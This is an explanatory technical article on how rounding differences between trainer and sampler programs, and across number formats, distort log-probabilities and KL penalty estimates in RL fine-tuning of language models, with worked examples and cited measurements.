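# Numerical precision mismatches in KL-regularized fine-tuning and their effects on what models learn

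## KL-regularized fine-tuning and the number formats it runs in

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining on large amounts of text sets these probabilities, and fine-tuning adjusts them. One common fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts. A scoring rule gives each response a numerical reward, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The rule may be a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Many recipes also penalize the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the checkpoint where fine-tuning began.

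The KL penalty and most other parts of the training loss are differences between log-probabilities, which computers round. When the two log-probabilities in a difference come from different programs or number formats, their rounding errors may not cancel, and the remaining error enters the loss as if it were a real difference between models.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, KL-regularized fine-tuning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

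$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a positive constant. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-probability gap between the two models on the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

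The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. There are too many possible responses to average over, so training programs estimate the divergence from sampled tokens.

The KL penalty is useful even if the reward measures human preferences perfectly, because without it the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). When the reward comes from a learned model, the penalty also keeps the policy near text like the text that model learned from, where its scores are accurate (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

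With the penalty, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is maximized when the KL divergence is zero, which happens at $\pi=\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

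The constant $\beta$ sets how far a given reward can move the policy. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. The optimal policy is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the better response as the worse one at $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$.

### The losses that training programs use

REINFORCE, the simplest of the algorithms, samples responses and follows the gradient

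$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$. The advantage $A_t$ is the reward minus a baseline, meaning an estimate of the reward to expect at that point. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, tokens with a negative one less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average, provided that the sampled tokens come from the same distribution $\pi_\theta$ whose gradient the program takes.

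Generating responses is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handle this with an importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ (leaving out the preceding text). Their algorithm, PPO, maximizes the average over tokens of

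$$\min\left(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right),$$

and the loss is the negative of this. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. In the other direction there is no cutoff: a token that has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, this clipping averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping scored −0.39, worse than the random policy, and a KL penalty toward the old policy in place of clipping reached at most 0.74.

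PPO normally trains a second network to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its reward minus this mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, and the clipped formula is the same as in PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and only one update per batch. With one update per batch, the ratio should be exactly 1 at every token, so the clip never acts and the gradient is that of REINFORCE.

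The reference penalty can be applied in the reward or in the loss. RLHF with PPO has traditionally subtracted $\beta(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO adds a penalty term to the loss, with $\beta=0.04$ in *DeepSeekMath*. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many adaptations for training reasoning models switch the penalty off. Those runs need no reference model, but they still compare log-probabilities through the importance ratio.

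Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same KL-regularized objective without sampling during training. Its data are pairs of responses, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). The method assumes that people prefer $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Solving the formula for the optimum for the reward gives

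$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the difference. What is left is a loss in the policy and the reference alone, $-\log\sigma(m)$, with the margin

$$m=\beta\left[d(y_w)-d(y_l)\right],$$

where $d(y)$ is the policy's log-probability for the response $y$ minus the reference model's.

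When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the margin is initially zero for every pair. The gradient is largest for pairs that the policy, measured against the reference, ranks in the wrong order.

### Two programs and four log-probabilities

Most reinforcement-learning systems use two programs to compute what is in theory a single policy. A sampler such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses, and a trainer such as FSDP or Megatron computes gradients and updates the weights.

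The sampler and trainer are separate for speed. Generation is sequential because each new token depends on the tokens before it, so each one requires another pass through the model. Samplers are therefore built to process many unfinished responses at once and to keep the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) small and quick to read. The trainer already has the complete response, so it can process all positions in parallel, but it must keep the values it needs to compute the gradient. Lambert describes answers of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens in reasoning training, which make generation the main bottleneck. Generating them with the trainer would waste most of the hardware's capacity.

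After an update, the trainer sends its new weights to the sampler. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even with identical weights, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token because their code, order of addition and numerical precision differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the gap at one token as the trainer's log-probability minus the sampler's. When the weights are identical, this gap is called the numerical discrepancy. Many systems also let the sampler keep generating with old weights while the trainer moves ahead, and the resulting difference is called policy lag. Together, the numerical discrepancy and policy lag make up the training-inference mismatch.

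A training step may therefore use up to four log-probabilities for one token. Below, $p$ stands for the trainer's probabilities and $q$ for the sampler's.

| Log-probability | Weights | Program that computes it | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trainer, $\log p_\theta$ | Latest | Trainer, with gradients | Policy gradient; update ratio; KL penalty in the loss; DPO margin |
| Trainer at sampling time, $\log p_{\text{old}}$ | Those that generated the batch | Trainer, without gradients | Update ratio; mismatch ratio; KL penalty in the reward |
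| Sampler, $\log q_{\text{old}}$ | Those that generated the batch | Sampler, during generation | Mismatch ratio |
| Reference, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Frozen | Usually the trainer's software, without gradients | KL penalty; DPO margin |

The update ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ measures how far training has moved the policy since the batch began. The mismatch ratio $p_{\text{old}}/q_{\text{old}}$ compares the two programs at the same weights and would be 1 in exact arithmetic. Some systems skip the second row of the table and divide $p_\theta$ by $q_{\text{old}}$ directly, which merges the two ratios. DPO needs only the first and last rows. Its training loop has no sampler, so a discrepancy can enter its margin only through the computations of the policy and the reference model.

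### Number formats

A floating-point number is stored in base-2 scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set a power of two, and the mantissa bits set where the number falls between that power and the next. Adding exponent bits allows larger and smaller numbers, while adding mantissa bits puts the representable numbers closer together.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
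|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

The spacing between neighboring floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. In BF16 it is 0.0078 between 1 and 2 but 0.0625 between 8 and 16, so the format cannot represent any number between 8 and 8.0625. A result in such a gap rounds to the nearer neighbor, with an error of up to half the spacing.

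FP16 and BF16 use the same amount of memory but divide it differently between range and precision. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace how BF16 became the usual choice for training. Small gradients can round to zero in FP16. The standard remedy is loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divides the gradients by the same factor before the weight update. Loss scaling works, but it needs extra coordination when training is spread across many machines. BF16 avoids this problem because it has the range of FP32, but its values are spaced eight times as far apart as those of FP16.

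Smaller formats save more memory and time. They include the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats and INT8, which stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 with a scale factor, so its values are evenly spaced. These formats are most attractive for the sampler. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) notes that some samplers compress the KV cache or calculate in low precision to speed up generation, and *FP8-RL* (2026) presents a reinforcement-learning system built around 8-bit numbers. If the sampler uses a smaller format while the trainer stays in BF16, the two programs differ in number format as well as in code.

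### Why the order of addition matters

Two programs can disagree even in the same format, because rounded addition is not associative, so the sum can depend on how the terms are grouped. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives a small example in FP4, whose only non-negative values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The sum (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 needs no rounding, since FP4 includes both 1 and 3, and the result is 3. In 0.5 + (0.5 + 2), the bracket is 2.5 before rounding, exactly halfway between 2 and 3, and the usual rule for ties (choose the neighbor whose last mantissa bit is 0) rounds it to 2. Adding the other 0.5 gives 2.5 again, which also rounds to 2, so the total is 2 instead of 3.

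Each entry in a language model's matrix multiplications is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum into pieces and combines the partial results, and how it splits the sum depends on the shape of the input. The sampler feeds in one new token for each of many responses, while the trainer feeds in whole responses, so even identical GPU code can add the products in a different order, as Marek and Ryabinin explain. GPUs usually keep the running sum in FP32, which makes the effect of the order much smaller than in the 4-bit example but does not remove it.

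Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one. Many of their layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process that token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in many experiments on this subject, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. Qi and colleagues list expert selection among the precision-sensitive operations. If the two candidates for the last place have scores of 0.501 and 0.500, BF16 rounds both to 0.5, and a rounding error elsewhere in the network can determine which one is selected. The trainer and the sampler may then send the same token through different experts, which have different weights.

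## How rounding changes a token's log-probability

Expert selection is one of many steps at which the trainer and the sampler can produce different results. To predict the next token, a model turns the text so far into vectors and passes them through a few dozen layers of matrix products, attention (which combines information from different positions) and normalization (which rescales a vector to a standard size). The output layer then multiplies the last vector by a large matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

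Both programs round at every step, but identical errors cancel, so a discrepancy needs a step where the two programs round differently.

### Where the programs round differently

The weights themselves can differ between the trainer and the sampler, because many trainers keep a master copy in FP32, so that small updates can add up, and send the sampler a BF16 copy. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the size of the gradient. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) calculates that at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 1.0 has to move in one direction for about 3,900 steps before its BF16 copy changes, and a weight of 0.01 for about 39. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that at this learning rate, only 0.3–0.7% of the sampler's weights change per step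 in Qwen3-1.7B.

Whether this rounding produces a discrepancy depends on how the trainer computes. In ordinary mixed-precision training, the trainer also casts its weights to BF16 before each matrix product, so the trainer and sampler use the same rounded weights. In the runs reported in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, the gap between trainer and sampler stayed near 0.01 in log-probability per token. The gap between the FP32 master weights and the sampler's copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45, but comparing the trainer with the sampler would not have revealed it.

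If the trainer computes in FP32, that hidden gap enters the loss. Hugging Face measured it on Qwen3-0.6B by running the trainer's weights through both an FP32 and a BF16 forward pass. The absolute difference in log-probability averaged 0.076 over 100 steps. Its standard deviation across tokens rose from 0.043 at the start, when the weights were still exact BF16 numbers and only the arithmetic differed, to 0.244 by step 50. Hugging Face attributes the growth to master weights moving away from the nearest BF16 values.

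Rounding to smaller formats causes larger errors. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), rounding every linear-layer weight of a 28-layer model to the 8-bit format E4M3 changed the logits by up to about 1.

Matrix products come next. Hugging Face gives a rough estimate of the error that BF16 adds compared with exact arithmetic. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most one part in 256. If the errors are independent and average zero, the error in a sum of $d$ products grows with $\sqrt d$, and carrying it through $L$ layers adds a factor of $\sqrt L$:

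$$|\text{error}|\sim\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{d}\;\sigma\;2^{-8},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of one product. With 28 layers and 1,536 products per sum, this is about $0.8\,\sigma$. The sum itself is typically about $39\,\sigma$ if its terms have random signs, so the relative error is around 2%. Two BF16 programs share part of this error because they round the same inputs. What they do not share comes mostly from the order of addition and from where they round intermediate results.

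The order of addition can vary even within one program. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making a model's output repeatable, lists the operations that compute long sums: matrix products, attention, normalization, and the AllReduce step that combines partial results from several GPUs. A sampler groups waiting requests into a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits these sums. The log-probability of a token can therefore depend on how many other requests the sampler is serving.

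Two programs that store a model in BF16 can also round in different places, because each may keep different intermediate results in higher precision. Suppose an operation $f$ is followed by $g$, and let $R$ stand for rounding to BF16. One program may compute $R(g(R(f(x))))$ and the other $R(g(f(x)))$. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* calls this difference a rounding-location mismatch. For example, if $f$ returns 1.003 and $g$ subtracts 1, the first program gets 0 and the second gets about 0.003, because BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078 and the first program rounds 1.003 to 1 before subtracting.

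Rounding differences often arise in attention. A simple implementation stores the attention weights in BF16 between two matrix products, while a fused implementation does both products in one GPU routine and keeps the intermediate values in FP32. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compared the two. With everything in FP32, they agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit. In BF16, the largest logit difference across the vocabulary averaged 2.08, and the most probable token changed on 8.0% of prompts. The largest difference may belong to a token that the model would almost never choose, but the changed top tokens show that the error also affected likely ones.

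*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama-1.1B and found that the length of the error vector rose from 0.92 before the output layer to 4.63 after it. Most of this fivefold increase comes from the number of entries growing from 2,048 to 32,000. The typical error per entry rose only from about 0.020 to 0.026.

If the program then stores its logits in BF16, it rounds them again. For logits between 16 and 32, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so this rounding can add an error of up to 0.0625, more than twice the typical error in TinyLlama. One proposed fix therefore keeps the output layer in FP32.

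The last steps are computing the log-probability from the logits with a log-softmax and storing the result. Hugging Face's code converts the logits to FP32 first, which makes the log-softmax accurate but cannot restore digits that the logits have already lost. Storing the result in BF16 would lose more digits, because BF16 values are 0.0039 apart between −0.5 and −1 and 0.0625 apart between −8 and −16. If a program stores the probability instead, every value above about 0.998 rounds to 1 in BF16, so nearly certain tokens can't be distinguished from certain ones.

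### From logit errors to log-probability errors

Write $u_v$ for the sampler's logit for token $v$. The sampler's log-probability for the chosen token $a$ is

$$\log q_a=u_a-\log\sum_v e^{u_v}.$$

Now suppose that the trainer's logits are $u_v+\delta_v$. To find the effect of small $\delta_v$, take the derivative of $\log q_a$ with respect to each logit. The first term contributes 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others. The second contributes $-e^{u_v}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$, which is $-q_v$. Multiplying each derivative by its $\delta_v$ and adding up gives

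$$\log p_a-\log q_a\;\approx\;\delta_a-\sum_v q_v\,\delta_v.$$

The log-probability error is the error in the chosen token's logit minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit errors.

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so shifting every logit by the same amount $c$ changes a token's log-probability by $c-c=0$. Rounding shifts logits by different amounts, because each logit lies at its own distance from the nearest representable number. The spacing between representable numbers may also differ for logits of different sizes.

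In a vocabulary of three tokens, sampler logits of 20.05, 19.20 and 17.10 give probabilities of about 0.68, 0.29 and 0.04. If the trainer computes the same logits but stores them in BF16, they round to 20, 19.25 and 17.125. The errors are −0.05, +0.05 and +0.025, and their probability-weighted mean is about −0.018. The formula subtracts this mean from the first token's error, which predicts that the token's log-probability changes by −0.05 + 0.018 = −0.032. The exact change is −0.033.

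The effect is easier to state in odds, the probability that the model chooses a token divided by the probability that it does not. If the two programs differ only in token $a$'s logit, by $\delta_a$, that token's odds differ by a factor of exactly $e^{\delta_a}$. For logits between 16 and 32, one BF16 step is 0.125, which changes the odds by about 13%. One FP16 step in that range is 0.0156, which changes them by about 1.6%.

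### Why uncertain tokens move most

Yu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an exact formula for the mismatch ratio. Let $\varepsilon$ be the trainer's log-odds for the sampled token minus the sampler's:

$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Taking exponentials and multiplying by $1-p$ gives

$$(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}=\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q}=\frac pq-p,$$

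and therefore

$$\frac pq=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},\qquad \frac pq-1=(1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks the effect on tokens of which the model is nearly certain. If the model gives a token 99.9%, even a large change in its odds barely changes its probability, because all the other tokens share only 0.1%. The probability of an unlikely token, by contrast, changes almost in proportion to its odds.

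| Trainer's probability $p$ | Mismatch ratio at $\varepsilon=0.125$ | Mismatch ratio at $\varepsilon=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.013 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.0013 | 1.06 |
| 0.999 | 1.00013 | 1.006 |

The first-order formula also contains the factor $(1-q_a)$. Separating the chosen token from the weighted mean gives $(1-q_a)$ times the difference between that token's logit error and the average error of the alternatives. For small errors, $\varepsilon$ is this difference.

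The analysis above is useful for real tokens only if $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend strongly on confidence. Yu and colleagues checked this on about 12 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model, which they divided into 18 groups by confidence, with probabilities from about 0.3 to within about two millionths of 1. The median of $\varepsilon$ stayed within 0.006 of zero in every group, and its typical size (the median absolute deviation) varied only between 0.157 and 0.288. The typical size of the log-probability discrepancy, by contrast, varied by a factor of about 320,000. It was 0.115 for tokens with a probability below 0.5, 0.0064 between 0.9 and 0.99, and 0.00001 above 0.999. Yu and colleagues propose a correction, calibrated importance sampling, that relies on $\varepsilon$ varying so little with confidence.

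Hugging Face found the same pattern on Qwen3-0.6B, where the discrepancy between FP32 and BF16 was about 50 times larger for rare tokens than for common ones. Many tokens in a typical response are close to certain, and their near-zero discrepancies lower the average. The average over all tokens is therefore a poor measure of the discrepancy on tokens where the model had more than one plausible option.

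### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

To measure these differences in practice, Yu and colleagues loaded identical weights into Hugging Face Transformers as the trainer and vLLM as the sampler, both in BF16. They compared a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, with a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which uses all its weights for every token. At 6,000 positions per model, they recorded the 256 highest-scoring tokens in each program, which gave about 1.5 million matched pairs. They also computed $\varepsilon$ for about 12 million sampled tokens per model, excluding those whose probability had rounded to 1 (3.7% for the dense model and 0.5% for the mixture-of-experts model).

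| | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logit differences $\delta$: standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of $\delta$ beyond ±0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest $\delta$ in absolute value | 1.00 | 10.47 |
| Log-odds differences $\varepsilon$: standard deviation | 0.100 | 0.295 |
| 99.9th percentile of the absolute value of $\varepsilon$ | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Share of $\varepsilon$ beyond ±1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
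| Largest $\varepsilon$ in absolute value | 2.13 | 19.38 |

Most differences are near zero in both models, and the dense model's are about the size that BF16 rounding would produce. The mixture-of-experts model also has a long tail of larger differences. For about one in 90 of its sampled tokens, the odds differ between the programs by a factor of more than 2.7, compared with about one in 3,600 for the dense model.

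Expert selection appears to be a large part of the reason. This model has 24 layers, and each sends a token to four experts. The two programs chose different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 layers per position, and they chose the same sets in every layer at only 8.0% of positions. At those positions, 4.5% of the logit differences were beyond ±0.5, compared with 18.5% at positions where the programs disagreed in seven or more layers. The trend remained when Yu and colleagues excluded near-ties, counting only disagreements in which the router had scored one expert higher by more than 0.001.

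These figures are correlations, and the cause could partly run the other way. If the two programs' vectors already differ a lot at some position, the programs should be more likely to choose different experts there, and the logit differences should also be larger. Different expert choices at the current position also cannot explain the whole gap between the models. Even where the programs chose the same experts in all 24 layers, the standard deviation was 0.240, three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in expert choice at earlier tokens carry over, since attention uses the vectors computed there. They could not isolate this effect in their data because the programs had chosen the same experts throughout the preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens. A cleaner test would force the trainer to use the sampler's experts, as routing replay does.

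### What the discrepancy looks like on single tokens

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first version of the zero-mismatch paper, examines the sentence "The problem states that there exist real numbers", which Qwen3-8B wrote while solving a competition problem. The sampler always chose the most probable token, and the sampler and the trainer used the same BF16 weights. Their log-probabilities differ by at most 0.001 on six of the eight words. At "that", the sampler's log-probability is −0.694 and the trainer's is −0.827, which correspond to probabilities of 50% and 44%. The trainer's top choice at this point is a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of 56%.

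The numbers are consistent with a difference of a few BF16 steps. In the trainer, the colon's logit is 0.25 higher than that of "that", which is two steps for logits between 16 and 32. The sampler's log-probability of −0.694 is almost exactly ln(1/2), the value it would have if the two tokens' logits were equal.

The word "exist" in the same sentence illustrates the factor $1-p$. Its log-odds differ by about 0.24 between the sampler and the trainer, nearly the same as for "that" (0.25). But its log-probability differs by only 0.008 (−0.030 in the sampler and −0.038 in the trainer), compared with 0.133 for "that", because both programs gave "exist" a probability of about 96–97%.

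Near-ties like the one at "that" account for almost all changes of the top token. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared three ways of computing a model's most probable continuation with a reference run, and looked at the first token where each output differed from the reference. Of 296 such differences, 39.2% occurred at an exact tie between the two highest BF16 logits, although only 1.5% of all positions have one. The gap between those logits was 0.25 or less in 99.7% of cases, compared with a median of 3.12 over all positions. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* found that internal errors were about as large in runs where the output stayed the same as in runs where it changed, and that the two groups differed in the gap between the top two tokens. Counting changed tokens is therefore a poor way to measure the discrepancy, since an error of the same size usually changes the probabilities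 without changing the top token.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tracked the absolute discrepancy in log-probability through a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model. The mean in each batch stayed small, but the maximum sometimes came close to 1.0, where one program gives the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

Meituan's LongCat team reports much larger gaps in *LongCat-Next* (2026), a paper on a model for text, images and audio. During reinforcement learning, some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but only about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001 on average. In log-odds, the gap between 0.4 and 0.01 is about 4.2, or more than 30 BF16 steps of 0.125, so rounding the final logits cannot explain it. The team attributes the gaps to hardware or numerical precision,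 but it compared the sampler with the policy in training, so policy lag may account for some of the difference.

When a rounding error makes the sampler overestimate a token's probability, the token is more likely to enter the training data. A token with a true probability of 1% would rarely appear, but a sampler that gives it 40% will pick it often. The rest of the response then follows a token that the trainer considers very unlikely. The LongCat team found that one or a few such tokens were often enough to ruin a whole response. The number of responses containing a gap above 0.4 between the sampler and the trainer rose along with the size of the gradients and the randomness of the policy's output.

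## Computing a small KL divergence in finite precision

An error of 0.05 in a log-probability of −3 is relatively small, but it can be large compared with the KL penalty. At the start of fine-tuning, the policy and the reference model nearly agree, so the KL divergence between them is much smaller than the gaps between their log-probabilities.

### A second-order quantity

Suppose the policy gives token $v$ the probability $\pi_v$ and the reference model gives it $\pi_v(1+\delta_v)$, where $\delta_v$ is small. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so $\sum_v\pi_v\delta_v=0$. Expanding the logarithm gives

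$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_v\pi_v\log(1+\delta_v)\;\approx\;-\sum_v\pi_v\delta_v+\tfrac12\sum_v\pi_v\delta_v^2\;=\;\tfrac12\sum_v\pi_v\delta_v^2.$$

When two models are close, the first-order terms in the KL divergence between them cancel, so the divergence depends mainly on the squared differences. Halving the distance between the models therefore divides the divergence by about four, while the individual terms in the sum shrink only by about half.

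If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 under the policy, and 0.505 and 0.495 under the reference model, the two terms of the KL divergence are −0.004975 and +0.005025, and their sum is 0.00005. A 1% error in either term is about as large as the divergence itself.

### Estimates from sampled tokens

Training programs often keep only the log-probability of the token that the sampler chose, which rules out a sum over the vocabulary. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates that need nothing else. Let $x$ be the reference model's log-probability for the sampled token minus the policy's, and let $r=e^x$ be the corresponding ratio of probabilities. The estimates are

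$$k_1=-x,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12x^2,\qquad k_3=e^x-1-x.$$

The average of $k_1$ over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence by definition. But $k_1$ is negative whenever the reference model gives the token a higher probability than the policy does, so single values scatter widely around a small mean. $k_2$ uses the square of $k_1$, so it is never negative, and its average is close to the KL divergence when the models are close. Schulman's $k_3$ adds $r-1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero, because $\sum_v\pi_v\,(\pi_{\text{ref},v}/\pi_v)=1$, and it offsets most of the scatter. Since $e^x\ge 1+x$, $k_3$ is never negative in exact arithmetic.

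Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with a divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, while that of $k_2$ and $k_3$ was 1.42 times. Estimating the divergence to within about 10% would take about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and 200 with $k_3$. The bias of $k_2$ was 0.2%, but it rose to 25% when the true divergence was 0.5.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* that sampling noise alone can make the plain sampled KL estimate negative. A negative estimate in a training log is therefore no proof of a rounding problem, although a negative $k_3$ can only come from arithmetic error.

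### Cancellation in k3

At $x=0.0001$, the true value of $k_3$ is approximately $x^2/2$, or $5\times10^{-9}$. A program that follows the formula first computes $e^x\approx1.000100005$. FP32 numbers just above 1 are $1.2\times10^{-7}$ apart, so rounding this result can cause an error of up to $6\times10^{-8}$, twelve times the true value. Subtracting 1 and then $x$ cancels most of the number but not the rounding error. With a correctly rounded exponential, the program returns $1.7\times10^{-8}$, more than three times the true value. At $x=0.00014$, the exponential rounds down, and the program returns $-4.8\times10^{-8}$ instead of $+9.8\times10^{-9}$.

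The standard remedy is a library function called expm1, which computes $e^x-1$ without first forming a number near 1:

$$k_3=\mathrm{expm1}(x)-x.$$

FP32 numbers near 0.0001 are about $7\times10^{-12}$ apart, so at $x=0.0001$ rounding changes $\mathrm{expm1}(x)-x$ by less than 0.1%. Some cancellation remains because $\mathrm{expm1}(x)$ and $x$ agree more closely as $x$ shrinks, but it ruins the result only when $x$ is near $10^{-7}$. For such values a program can use the series $x^2/2+x^3/6+\dots$ instead.

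*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) analyzes the same expression, which is also the exact KL divergence between two exponential distributions. If $u$ is half the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number, the relative error is about $2u/x^2$, which exceeds 100% when $|x|$ is below $\sqrt{2u}$.

| Format used for the arithmetic | $u$ | Log-ratio below which the error can exceed the answer |
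|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00035 |
| FP16 | 0.00049 | 0.031 |
| BF16 | 0.0039 | 0.088 |

The naive formula would be useless in BF16 for most tokens early in a run, but in FP32 it fails only for tokens that contribute almost nothing to the penalty.

### Errors already in the log-probabilities

Using expm1 fixes the arithmetic of the estimator, but it cannot fix an $x$ that was wrong to begin with. Let $e$ be the error in $x$, and suppose that it has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ and is unrelated to $x$. Averaging over the error gives

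$$\mathbb{E}[k_1]=-x,\qquad \mathbb{E}[k_2]=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[k_3]\approx(e^x-1-x)+\tfrac12\sigma^2e^x.$$

Errors in $k_1$ average out, but errors in $k_3$ do not, because the exponential increases more for a positive error than it decreases for a negative one of the same size. Since $e^x$ averages 1 over the policy's tokens, the errors add about $\sigma^2/2$ per token to $k_3$. With $\sigma=0.05$, that is 0.00125 per token, or 1.25 nats (units of the natural logarithm) over a response of 1,000 tokens, so a policy still identical to its reference model would appear to have moved by that much. With $k_1$, independent errors of this size would give a single response an error with a standard deviation of about 1.6 nats, but averaging over many responses would shrink it.

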